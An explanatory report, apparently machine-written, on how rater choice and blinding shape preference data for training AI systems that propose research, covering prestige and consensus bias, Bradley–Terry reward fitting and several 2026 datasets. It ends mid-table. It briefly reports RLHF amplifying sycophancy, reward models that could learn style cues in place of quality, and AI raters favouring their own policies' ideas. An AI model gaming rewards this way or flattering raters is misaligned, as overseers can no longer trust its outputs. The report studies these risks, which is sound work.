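# Choosing and blinding raters for research preference data

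## Research preference data and the two biases at issue

Research preference data records which research ideas raters judged better than others. A typical entry contains two written ideas and a label for the one a rater preferred. The rater may be a working scientist, a student or an AI model. Developers collect this data to train AI systems that propose research. When a system solves a mathematics problem or writes code, developers can often check the result automatically and reward the system if it is correct. They can't check a proposed experiment this way until someone runs it, so the reward has to come from raters' judgment, and whatever sways the raters can influence the ideas that the trained system proposes.

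This report covers two biases. Prestige bias occurs when raters score an idea higher or lower because of who wrote it or where it was written. Consensus bias occurs when they score an idea higher than it deserves because it fits what the field already believes or works on.

### From written ideas to a trained system

In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) went through the whole process on a small scale. Five language models each wrote one idea for each of 400 real research requests, which gave 2,000 ideas. Two PhD researchers and three language models then rated all of them. The PhD researchers rated how much they liked each idea on a five-point scale from −2 to 2.

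Gu and colleagues next trained a separate reward model for each rater, which reads an idea and returns a score, to match the scores that rater had given. Finally they trained the policy, the model that writes new ideas. It wrote eight ideas for a request, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made the policy more likely to write ideas like those that scored above the average of the eight. A second model deducted points for faults such as misreporting earlier work. The raters took no part in this stage. When the two PhD researchers afterwards compared their own policy's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an older and more general model, they preferred the policy's in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, majorities small enough that chance could produce either.

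Some other projects collect scores and turn them into pairs later. For *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge AI safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had researchers score each proposal from 1 to 5, then kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used no raters. They paired papers from the same field and year, labelled the more cited paper as the better one, and trained a judge on about 720,000 such pairs. The judge then compared the new ideas in each batch in a tournament, and each idea's share of wins became its reward. They used comparisons on the grounds that no universal standard exists for scoring a single idea, while choosing between two is easier. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trains a policy against a learned estimate of impact.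 Every evaluator in its tests, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, rated that policy's ideas above those of the same model without the reward training.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from "A beat B" to a score for each idea, most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives every idea a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers idea A to idea B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

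P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

For example, idea A might be a plan to test whether a soil fungus helps wheat survive a drought, and idea B a plan to breed wheat with deeper roots. If the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the gap is 0.8, and the predicted share of raters who prefer A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal scores would give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

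The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how the fitting works. Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If a rater picks the fungus, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picks the roots, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty, so a surprising choice moves them more than an expected one. When 69 of 100 raters choose the fungus, the adjustments in the two directions cancel, and the gap between the scores stays at 0.8.

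The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. If a famous name at the top of the page won the fungus another 11 votes, the gap would settle at ln(80/20), about 1.39, and the reward model would score the increase as quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Training a policy against the scores can then enlarge the error, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues for raters who like being agreed with.

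### Prestige bias and consensus bias

The wheat proposals illustrate both biases. Suppose a hundred soil scientists read the fungus proposal under the letterhead of a famous research institute, and another hundred, chosen at random from the same pool, read the identical pages under the name of a small agricultural college. The institute's version averages 4.0 out of 5 and the college's 3.4. Apart from chance, only the name can explain the 0.6-point difference, so this is the size of the prestige bias.

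*Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review that covers bias in peer review, describes the same tendency to favour successful researchers and prestigious institutions. According to *Prestige over merit* (2025), institutional prestige is the best documented of the advantages that come from an author's identity, while the evidence on gender and race is more mixed. A funder might fairly care who will do the work, but the author's standing is irrelevant when a reward model scores ideas alone. The policy has no institutional affiliation, but if the ratings are biased, it can pick up the topics, vocabulary and scale of work that go with famous institutes.

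To illustrate consensus bias, suppose the proposals carry no names and most soil scientists believe drought tolerance depends on root depth. Suppose the fungus and root proposals are also equally likely to produce an equally useful result, though nobody could know this in advance. Raters show consensus bias if they rank the root proposal higher because it fits their field's view of drought. The 2022 review describes a similar bias, novelty bias, in which very novel work can struggle in peer review and end up in a lesser journal than it deserves.

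An expert may also favour the familiar approach because it works. A soil scientist who has watched three fungal treatments thrive in pots and fail in the field has a good reason to choose the roots, but her ratings look the same as those of a colleague who chose them out of habit. Baig and colleagues recorded their researchers' discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by cause. They traced 23% to different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and 9% to one researcher not knowing relevant earlier work. Some of those expectations presumably came from experience and some from fashion, and a collector cannot tell which from the ratings alone. Removing every preference for the familiar would therefore remove real knowledge too.

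### How prestige enters unsigned ideas

Raters can still identify authors after their names are removed. If a laboratory has studied one fungus for ten years, readers in the field can recognise its proposals from the topic. *Prestige over merit* notes that reviewers often recognise senior, well-established authors despite anonymity. The authors whom raters recognise therefore tend to be the ones whose prestige could earn them higher ratings.

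References can also reveal who wrote a paper, when half of them are to one group's work. They can bias a rater directly as well. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) examines citation bias, in which a reviewer favors submissions that cite the reviewer's own work. This bias could occur without the reviewer noticing it or the author intending it.

Raters can also infer what kind of institution a proposal came from by the scale of its plan, since a small college would not take forty field sites on three continents for granted. Collectors can prevent this by telling raters to assume the same resources for every project. Baig and colleagues specified four months, two research fellows and a set monthly computing budget.

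Many research preference datasets consist of ideas written by AI, so the author whose standing could bias raters is a machine. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave literary passages to 556 people and 13 AI models, with true, false or no labels of human or AI authorship. Both people and models favoured passages labelled as human-written. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 submissions to a machine learning conference and changed only the statement on how the authors had used AI. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with the entire work than when it denied any AI use. No reviewer's ratings changed significantly when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, coding or research. The study is preliminary, and it concerns finished papers and AI reviewers, so it is only indirect evidence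 about scientists reading proposals. Leysen and colleagues also cite an experiment on research proposals, in which telling an AI judge that a proposal was its own or another model's shifted the ratings.

How much this matters for preference data depends on how the ideas are paired. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so a penalty that raters apply equally to both ideas cancels out. The penalty stays in the data when an AI-written idea is paired with a human-written one, or when raters suspect that one idea is AI-written because it sounds more machine-made than the other. Distrust seems to arise when human and AI material are mixed in this way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites work in which readers penalised AI-written content when they believed that only some of the material was written by humans.

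A rating scale can itself reintroduce status. In the instructions that Baig and colleagues gave their raters, a 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time, experienced researcher acting as a mentor. A 3 meant the level of a research scholar on a training programme, a 2 meant surprisingly good for a language model but weak for a human, and a 1 meant a typical language-model idea. Every proposal in the set was AI-written. The anchors give raters something concrete to measure against, and the instructions urged them to judge concepts and not to hunt for machine-sounding text. Even so, a rater who thinks "a chatbot would write this" about a proposal has a reason to give it the lowest score. Raters can use a scale of liking, such as the one Gu and colleagues gave their PhD researchers, without imagining an author.

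### Four choices open to collectors

Blinding means not telling raters who or what produced an idea. It targets prestige bias, and works only to the extent that the text doesn't reveal the source. It can do little about consensus bias, because blinded raters still hold the beliefs of their field.

Style normalization means rewriting all ideas in a common format and tone. It also targets prestige bias, specifically the part that comes from how an idea is written, such as the polish of a well-staffed laboratory, fluent English, or stock phrases that make a reader suspect a machine wrote it. Gu and colleagues applied it later in the process, using a model to reword each of the policy's ideas plainly before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording alone would not earn a reward. They add that whether such rewriting preserves the content needs further checking.

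Collectors can also choose different raters. Insider raters work on the topic of an idea, and outsider raters do not. Bringing in outsiders, junior researchers or people from neighbouring fields is meant to reduce consensus bias, since they are thought to have less invested in the field's current beliefs. But these raters may know less about the topic. According to the 2022 review, a researcher from a distant field may undervalue a study because they don't understand why it matters. One from a rival school may see no value in it at all.

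The remaining choice is to weight raters by track record, meaning how well their past judgments matched what later happened. This could reduce either bias, but only if following famous names or the field's opinion led raters to wrong predictions in the past. It also requires known outcomes, which are scarce.

### The missing answer key

Hardly anyone knows how good a research idea is before someone carries it out. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that assessing the scientific impact of their policy's ideas would require doing the studies. Baig and colleagues used human judgment as a proxy for true merit and looked for cases where their researchers agreed. Before any discussion, other researchers shared a rater's preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

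Inter-rater agreement, the rate at which two raters prefer the same idea in a pair, is a common yardstick in this literature, but it can mislead. Raters who all recognise the same famous laboratory will agree with one another because of it, so hiding the laboratory's name might lower agreement while improving the judgments. Averaging over more raters does not remove a shared bias, which is an error the raters have in common.

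Research ideas can also be judged by later events, but the usual measures partly reflect the field's opinion. Tong and colleagues define scientific taste by potential long-term impact, which they measure in citations and describe as a community's verdict. Researchers can cite work because it is good, but also because it is orthodox or comes from a well-known group. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores AI models by how closely their proposals match what research communities went on to publish, so the scoring itself favors models that share a community's habits. In the same project, experts reviewed proposals without knowing their origin and rated those with ideas found in no human paper lowest. The paper interprets this as a sign of weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That may be right, but experts with a strong consensus bias would have given the same ratings.

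Prestige bias is easier to detect than consensus bias because an experimenter can change the name attached to a text and measure how far the ratings move, without knowing how good the idea is. This test doesn't work for consensus bias, since making an idea more orthodox turns it into a different idea. To study consensus bias, researchers have to compare raters who are more and less close to a field, or wait to see which ideas work out.

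## How recent AI research-judgment datasets chose and blinded their raters

At least four recent projects have collected expert judgments in areas with no answer key, and they chose and blinded their raters differently. Baig and colleagues turned researchers' preferences between AI safety proposals into a benchmark, a fixed test for AI models. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had computer scientists compare AI-written proposals in pairs and used their votes to rank the AI systems that wrote them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, rated critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Raters of critiques, like raters of research ideas, have no answer key, since nobody can look up whether an argument about free will succeeds.

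Baig and colleagues used the procedure with the most steps. They began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, inferred a question that might have prompted each proposal, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each. Four researchers independently scored each proposal and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues required strong confidence after the discussion as well as the two-point gap described earlier, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs of proposals, drawn from 50 proposals. If every session took its allotted time, the raters spent about 90 hours in total,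 or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark.

| Dataset | Raters | Hidden from raters | Control of the text | How ratings were combined | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | 10 AI safety researchers with 6 months to 4 years of experience | No author to hide, since one AI model wrote every proposal | Common format, 200–250 words | One confident rater's preference labels each pair | 53% before discussion and filtering, 68% after |
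| Gu and colleagues | 2 PhD researchers and 3 AI models | Which of five AI models wrote each idea | None before rating, neutral rewriting during training | Not combined, one reward model per rater | A reward model trained on one PhD researcher matched the other on about 75% of pairs |
| Chen and colleagues | 105 computer science researchers | Which AI system wrote each proposal | Same background literature, length left free | Bradley–Terry score for each system | 56.8% on overall quality |
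| Cooper and colleagues | 6 people, one of whom gave 946 of 1,458 ratings | Source of each critique, except in some early ratings | None, but clarity scored separately | Each rater's scores kept separate | Four raters gave one published example 0.27 to 0.35 out of 1 |

The agreement figures don't form a league table, because the projects counted ties differently and measured different things.

### Who did the rating

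Chen and colleagues went furthest in matching raters to topics. They collected papers that participants had written or recently studied, and used these to find more papers in the same areas. AI systems received the titles and abstracts of each paper's references and proposed something new based on them. Each pair of proposals then went to a researcher who claimed expertise in that paper's topic. The panel included PhD students, professors and industry researchers.

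Baig and colleagues recruited researchers from an AI safety training fellowship and an independent AI safety research centre. These researchers sometimes judged proposals outside their specialism, and the paper recommends that future projects assign people to narrower areas of expertise. This should reduce factual errors, but it would also mean that only people invested in a topic would judge ideas about it.

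The two PhD researchers in the study by Gu and colleagues must have been outsiders on many of the 400 requests, which covered ten broad areas, from machine learning to law and the humanities. None of the four projects gave the same ideas to insiders and outsiders to see whether their choices differed.

Two of the ten researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues supplied most of the labels, one for 38 of the 92 pairs and the other for 27. Four supplied none. The labels were this concentrated because only a rater who felt sure and gave widely spaced scores could provide one. Before Baig and colleagues capped how often a proposal could appear, the leading rater had provided 110 of 166 labels. Other researchers' scores served as a check on the labels but did not change them, so a model that does well on this benchmark has mostly learned to predict two people's judgments.

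Ratings are even more concentrated in the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, where Emery Cooper gave 65% of them. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) later used 747 of the critiques to score AI models, and measured each model's error by its distance from a single reference rater. The rater's overall impression usually carries half the weight in that error. Relying on one person avoids the noise from mixing different standards, but if she undervalues a school of philosophy, a model loses marks for rating it fairly.

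### What the raters could not see

Baig and colleagues kept the author constant, which serves much the same purpose as hiding it, because any penalty raters give machine-written work mostly cancels out within a pair. Gu and colleagues compared ideas from five AI models of very different ability, so they hid the models' names and the order in which the ideas were generated. Chen and colleagues also hid the names, and randomized which of the two proposals appeared on the left.

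Cooper and colleagues changed their method partway through. Raters could see the source of the critique when making some of the early ratings, but the team then hid it because it could obviously influence them. The team initially left tags visible because they were harmless topic labels such as "decision theory", but hid them after starting to use other tags that could sway a rater. It would be hard to tell how much the source mattered by comparing average ratings from before and after it was hidden, because the critiques differed too.

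Cooper and colleagues warn that raters could often tell when an AI had written a critique, even though its source was hidden. The long critiques that the team wrote itself also had a distinct style, so raters could in some cases recognise their own group's writing. These critiques were almost always strong, while the AI critiques, which made up about half of those rated, were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could therefore score well on the dataset just by learning these differences in style. A reward model trained on the dataset might learn them too. This problem would remain even if every rater had been fair, because style predicts quality in this dataset.

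Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial in a real selection round. In December 2025 they submitted two AI-written proposals for the next intake of the Anthropic fellowship, against proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. They had picked the two from 40 drafts, rearranged them to look like typical submissions and made minor edits to the style. The selectors did not know that an AI had written these proposals, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

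Two proposals are too few to estimate how AI-written ideas would fare in general. The trial does suggest that reformatting can hide AI authorship from experts who spend up to half an hour on a proposal. But every selector was blinded, so nobody knows whether the 37th-placed proposal would have ranked lower if selectors had known an AI wrote it.

The four datasets have the same gap, because none was designed to show the source to a random subset of raters and hide it from the rest. They therefore can't show how much prestige bias was removed by hiding the source, or whether there was much to remove. They do show that collectors can recruit experts, hide the source and collect a usable number of judgments, and they give a sense of how far experts agree.

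### Controlling length, format and tone

Baig and colleagues standardised the text before anyone rated it. An AI model expanded each proposal to 400–500 words and then compressed it to 200–250. It did this ten separate times, and an AI judge chose the best version. All the proposals ended up with the same sections and similar lengths. The procedure also changed the content, because the model put extra effort into the research questions and the approach during the expansion. It may therefore have improved some ideas more than others.

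In a side project, Baig and colleagues compared AI-written proposals with paraphrases of human-written ones, adjusting their prompts to give the two a similar style. They came to suspect that this favoured the AI, because the style rules also limited what kinds of ideas would fit. Each side won about half the time, with or without the comparisons they thought were affected, but the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the comparison couldn't settle much. Even so, normalizing style may put some kinds of ideas at a disadvantage. A format that suits a short experiment with a measurable outcome may not suit a theoretical idea, and rewriting the theory to fit could discard what was good about it.

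Chen and colleagues did not restrict the length of proposals, but measured its effect afterwards. Among pairs from systems of similar strength, raters preferred the longer proposal in 52.8% to 58.7% of cases, depending on the criterion. They then recalculated the rankings to adjust for length. The new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.75 to 0.88 (1 would mean an identical order), so the adjustment moved some systems noticeably. The adjusted rankings are not necessarily fairer, because the top systems wrote out equations, algorithms and experimental plans, while the weakest wrote something closer to an abstract. Raters who preferred the detailed proposals may have been rewarding length, or may have been able to see that the plan would work.

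Separate criteria don't necessarily solve this. The raters scored novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity as well as overall quality, but the systems' scores on any two of these correlated above 0.95. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a general reasoning ability that improves everything at once. Raters may instead have formed one impression of each proposal, partly from its presentation, and applied it to every criterion.

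Cooper and colleagues also used separate scores. Their raters judged how central the criticised point was, how strongly the critique attacked it, and whether the critique's claims were correct. They scored clarity and "dead weight", meaning text that adds nothing to the criticism, separately. Someone using the data later can at least see when a critique was rated highly despite poor clarity. Separate scoring leaves the text unchanged, so it cannot distort an idea as rewriting can, but it depends on raters being able to tell a clear argument from a strong one.

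Of the four, only Gu and colleagues report results with and without style normalization, although they tested it during training and not on human raters. The model that reworded the policy's ideas was instructed to use restrained language, remove promotional claims such as "revolutionary", and leave the scientific content alone. Gu and colleagues then trained another version of the policy without this step. Terra, an AI model, compared ideas from the two policies for 76 requests and chose those from the policy trained with rewriting in 45.

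A two-sided binomial test on 45 wins out of 76 gives p ≈ 0.14. If rewriting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in seven. The reward model had also learned from Terra's ratings, so the result measures how well the policy learned to produce ideas Terra prefers. It does not show whether humans would prefer those ideas, or whether rewriting reduces prestige bias. Removing the quality checks had a far larger effect, with Terra preferring the full system in 69 of 76 comparisons.

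### Discussion, confidence and agreement

Agreement between researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues rose from 53% to 68%. To measure it, they took one researcher's preference between two proposals and checked it against the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had not spoken with the first about those proposals. The 53% covers all preferences before discussion. The 68% covers only preferences after discussion that the researcher held with strong confidence. The full results, for proposals answering the same question, separate the two changes:

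| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. This may be because partners who persuade each other move closer together, but not necessarily closer to pairs who had a different conversation. Agreement rose only among strongly confident preferences, by nine points, and there were only 70 of these comparisons before discussion and 58 after. If the comparisons are independent, that rise is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

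Baig and colleagues also tested a simpler alternative, averaging each strongly confident researcher's score with the score their discussion partner gave before they talked. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% for the confident researchers alone. They take this as evidence that discussion adds something missing from the individual scores. That may be right, but the 57% figure is based on only 44 comparisons.

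The gain was also uneven across people, and it was smallest for the researcher whose labels dominate the benchmark. That researcher, who later supplied 38 of the benchmark's labels, made 30 of the 58 strongly confident comparisons. They agreed with the other pair on 59% of all preferences before discussion and 62% of strongly confident ones afterwards. The other six researchers with strongly confident preferences made the remaining 28 comparisons, and their agreement after discussion was about 75%.

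The recorded discussions suggest which disagreements talking could resolve. Besides the differing expectations and gaps in knowledge described earlier, the AI model that sorted the 129 disagreements attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and 6% to text that both found confusing. A partner can quickly clear these up, which should improve the label whatever either researcher believes about the field. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and ease of completion differently. If one researcher wants a safe result in four months and another wants a long shot that could change the field, discussion may clarify their choice without making either of them wrong. In one example, both researchers understood each other's case and kept their original rankings.

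Requiring wider score gaps had a bigger effect on agreement than discussion did. Baig and colleagues found that a minimum gap of two points raised agreement from 68% to 83% among strongly confident preferences after discussion, though only 18 comparisons remained. They then added pairs of proposals that answered different questions. On the final benchmark, other researchers' scores matched the labels 77% of the time, or about 70% without the four proposals that each appear in ten pairs.

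These filters discard close calls, which is sensible for a test with clear answers. But a reward model may need to learn from difficult choices, such as one between a solid but familiar proposal and a strange one that researchers disagree about. Selecting for agreement can also preserve any bias the raters share, for reasons given in the next section.

Cooper and colleagues used discussion more sparingly. When two people rated the same item very differently, they talked it over, and either could add a new rating if the other had pointed out something they had missed. The original rating stayed in the dataset, so later users can study both the independent and the revised judgments. Cooper also rechecked her own ratings where she differed most from the strongest AI raters. Such checks can catch slips, but because she made them only where she and the models disagreed, any revisions would tend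 to bring her closer to the models.

Chen and colleagues had no discussion stage. Two researchers who voted on the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, which Chen and colleagues consider comparable to the agreement in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's earlier study of human and AI ideas. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This seems to show much stronger agreement than 56.8%. Both figures could be correct if there were many ties and most disagreements were between a tie and a win rather than between opposite winners.

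Their ranking of systems was much more stable than the individual votes. When they repeatedly dropped a random half of the raters and recalculated the ranking, its correlation with the original averaged 0.98. Each system took part in at least 434 comparisons, enough for the noise to average out. This test would not reveal a preference that most computer scientists share, such as a taste for equations, because both halves of the panel would have it.

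### Instructions and selection that may favour the consensus

Three decisions by Baig and colleagues may have brought status or consensus into the ratings even though no author was named. The first is the scoring scale described earlier, which runs from 1 for a typical AI idea to 5 for an experienced mentor's. The instructions asked raters to imagine that they were mentors and described a 5 as something that would make a good post on Anthropic's own research blog. Of 1,071 scores, 20 were 5s and 524 were 1s or 2s, the two levels defined by comparison with AI. The proposals may have been weak, or raters may have hesitated to rate a machine's work as equal to a mentor's. To find out, a collector could give half the raters a scale that describes the project's likely value without mentioning AI or mentors.

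The second decision is which questions to answer. The instructions let researchers skip topics they didn't know and asked them to concentrate on areas where an experienced researcher in the domain would agree with their preferences, probably to keep out guesses. But suppose a soil scientist prefers the fungus proposal and expects most of her colleagues to pick the deeper roots. The instructions in effect tell her to spend her time on other questions. If she does, her preference will be missing because it is unusual, and the published ratings will make the field look more united than it is. The instructions could have told researchers to answer whenever they knew enough to judge, whether or not they expected others to agree.

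The third decision was to filter the proposals before any rater saw them. An AI model compared each candidate with the 93 proposals from full-time researchers and scored each comparison from 1 (a different area of research) to 5 (the same proposal). The candidate's highest score served as an estimate of its quality. An AI agent then chose three of the 20 candidates for each question, based on this estimate and on variety. Baig and colleagues judged that candidates more similar to the human proposals were better but less novel. They accepted the loss of novelty because they wanted high-quality examples for a benchmark.

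This could be the most consequential of the three for preference data, because raters cannot favour an unconventional proposal they never see, even if they are outsiders or blinded. A collector who wants to keep such a filter to save time could also have raters score a random sample of the candidates it rejects.

There is some evidence that the researchers did not strongly prefer familiar ideas among the proposals they rated. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was newer relative to the existing literature. The models' answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, so the researchers tended to choose the newer proposal. They also tended to choose the one the models considered harder to complete. This evidence is limited because the novelty judgments came from AI models, the preference labels came mostly from two people, and every proposal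 had already passed the similarity filter. Even so, researchers with a strong bias against novelty would have produced the opposite pattern.

Chen and colleagues made a similar check. Every set of proposals came from the background literature of a published paper, so they could measure how closely each system's proposals resembled that paper. Systems whose proposals were closer to the paper did not rank higher (the correlation was −0.04 for overall quality and −0.08 for novelty), though 24 systems are too few to rule out a modest effect. The check also doesn't cover topics. The published papers needed at least ten citations to qualify, so every proposal began from a problem that other researchers had already taken up.

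Work by Cooper and colleagues suggests that changing what raters judge could also limit consensus bias. They argue that people on opposite sides of a philosophical dispute can often agree that an argument is important even when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, a utilitarian can recognise a strong objection to utilitarianism. Their raters therefore scored a critique of a particular text rather than judging who was right overall. A collector of research preferences could similarly ask whether a proposed experiment would distinguish between two theories before asking which theory the rater expects to prove correct. No one has shown that this would make ratings of research ideas less orthodox, but it would at least give dissenting ideas credit for good design.

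### One reward model for each rater

Gu and colleagues kept each rater's judgments separate, trained a reward model on each rater's ratings, and tested every model on every rater's preferences. The test used 80 requests that the models had not trained on. Gu and colleagues also used these requests to choose which saved version of each model to keep, so the results may slightly overstate how well each model predicts its own rater's preferences. For each request, they took the pairs of ideas that a rater had ranked one above the other and counted how often a reward model put them in the same order. In the table, each row is the rater whose preferences the models predicted, and each column is the rater whose ratings trained the model. Terra, Gemini and Haiku are AI models.

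| Preferences to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | **77%** | 76% | 77% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini | 84% | **92%** | 91% | 71% | 60% |
| Haiku | 83% | 91% | **92%** | 72% | 60% |
| PhD 1 | 67% | 60% | 54% | **77%** | 75% |
| PhD 2 | 62% | 53% | 46% | 75% | **80%** |

The reward model trained on a rater's own ratings predicted that rater best, but sometimes by a tiny margin. The model trained on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's almost as well as Gemini's own model did, and each PhD researcher's model predicted the other researcher fairly well. Accuracy dropped sharply between human and AI raters. The model trained on Haiku's ratings matched PhD 2 on only 46% of pairs, no better than guessing. Part of that drop may come from the set-up, because the models trained on AI ratings also read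 a literature review and those trained on human ratings did not.

Three AI raters may therefore add much less variety than three independent raters would. If all five raters were pooled with equal weight, the three AI models would outvote the two humans on many pairs. Keeping a separate reward model for each rater makes this visible, but a policy trained on one person's reward model inherits that person's prejudices with nobody to offset them. That is acceptable in a personal assistant but less so in a system that proposes research for a whole field.

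High accuracy in this table doesn't mean good judgment, since a rater who always preferred the longer idea would be extremely easy to predict. Gu and colleagues asked the AI raters to judge the contribution and ignore persuasive wording, but they report no rewriting of the 2,000 ideas before rating. The raters could therefore have responded to differences among the five writing styles, and the reward models could have learned to do the same.

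A second test gives some evidence that the raters differ on more than wording. Gu and colleagues took the policies trained for Terra, Gemini and Haiku, reworded their ideas neutrally, and had each AI rater compare its own policy's ideas with the others'. Each rater preferred its own policy's ideas, and the other policies won between 3% and 37% of 30 comparisons. The human raters did not take part.

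Other results also suggest caution about replacing experts with AI raters. On the benchmark of Baig and colleagues, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and none of the other models was clearly better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Chen and colleagues got higher figures, from 60% to 73% on overall quality, perhaps because their systems differed more in quality than proposals from a single model do. Blinding hides a proposal's author from AI raters too, but every copy of a model shares these errors, so asking the same model repeatedly would not average them out.

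### Citations and publication records in place of raters

Some projects avoid recruiting raters. Tong and colleagues, as described earlier, used citations to train a judge on about 720,000 pairs of papers, thousands of times more than the 92 pairs in the benchmark of Baig and colleagues. As Gu and colleagues note, Gong, Li and Zhou used institutional publication records for a similar purpose in *LLMs Learn Scientific Taste from Institutional Traces across the Social Sciences* (2026). Such records already exist, so no volunteer has to spend an hour producing each label, and they reflect decisions that had real consequences for the people who made them.

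Labels based on citations can't be blinded. A developer can remove the authors' names before giving a paper to the AI judge, but the scientists who cited the paper usually knew who wrote it. Suppose a famous institute and a small agricultural college publish equally good studies of drought, and the institute's study gets 60 citations to the college's 40 because more people follow its work. The institute's study is then labelled as better. A judge learns little from one such pair, but if the same thing happens across thousands of pairs, it can learn to favour the topics and methods of famous institutes, even though their names were removed.

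Tong and colleagues matched papers by field and year. This prevents a paper from winning because it is older or belongs to a field that cites more, but it does not control for the author's reputation or remove consensus bias. A paper on a popular question still has more readers who might cite it than an equally good paper on a neglected one.

Publication records may carry similar biases. Editors and reviewers decide what is published, and in some fields they know the authors' names. A study that contradicts the prevailing view may face more objections, or may never be published. A judge trained on published work would then learn what editors and reviewers accepted, along with whatever real quality they recognised.

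A developer could reduce the prestige problem by comparing papers only with others by the same group, or by authors who had similar citation counts beforehand, so that reputation would explain less of the difference between them. This would leave fewer pairs, but a project with 720,000 could lose many and still have enough. Matching papers on how well they fit the field's beliefs would be harder, because someone would first have to rate each paper's fit.

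## What rater bias does to a learned reward

Averaging across raters reduces noise but not shared bias, so the harm that rating errors do to a reward model depends on how much of the error is shared. A simple model shows what this means for blinding, rewriting and the choice of raters.

### Shared bias and noise

Suppose a rater's score for an idea is a sum of five parts:

rating = merit + prestige effect + style effect + familiarity effect + noise

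Merit is what the collector wants to measure. The prestige effect is how much the author's name or institution raises or lowers the rating. The style effect comes from the prose, and the familiarity effect comes from how well the idea fits what the field already believes. These three effects vary somewhat between raters, and their combined average over the pool is the shared bias, b. Each rater's departure from that average counts as noise, as do the effects of tiredness and misreading.

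If n raters score the idea independently, the error of their average score is b + e, where e is the average of their noise. The square of this is b² + 2be + e². Noise has a mean of zero, so the middle term averages out to zero. If each rater's noise has variance σ², the sum of n independent noise terms has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the last term averages σ²/n. Therefore:

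mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

If raters share a bias of 0.8 and their noise has a variance of 1, a single rating has a mean squared error of 1.64. Averaging 25 ratings reduces the error to 0.68, and averaging a million would only reduce it to 0.64.

The formula assumes that each rater's noise is independent of the others'. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine what happens when raters' errors are correlated. They hypothesize that stressful working conditions may shift raters' preferences, but they use illustrative numbers and don't measure the effect. If a thousand raters work in groups of 200, and errors within a group correlate at 0.1, their ratings carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. Correlation makes the average less precise, but it doesn't change the size of a shared shift.

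Whether an error counts as shared bias also depends on who is on the panel. If the members of one laboratory all undervalue theory, their error is shared bias when every rater comes from that laboratory, but correlated noise when the raters come from many laboratories.

### A worked example

Idea A comes from a famous institute and idea B from a small agricultural college. B is better by 0.5 points. Raters see the names, and all of them add 0.8 points to A's rating. Each rating has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

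B's average lead over A is then centred on 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Each rater contributes noise to both scores, so the lead has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The chance that the average prefers B is:

P(B preferred) = Φ((0.5 − bonus) / (σ√(2/n)))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For one rater, the value is −0.3/1.41, or −0.21, and the chance of the right answer is 0.42. For 25 raters, the value is −1.06 and the chance falls to 0.14, so the extra raters have mostly made the wrong answer more likely.

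| Raters | Bonus for A | Noise | Chance of preferring B, 1 rater | Chance of preferring B, 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders who see the names | 0.8 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
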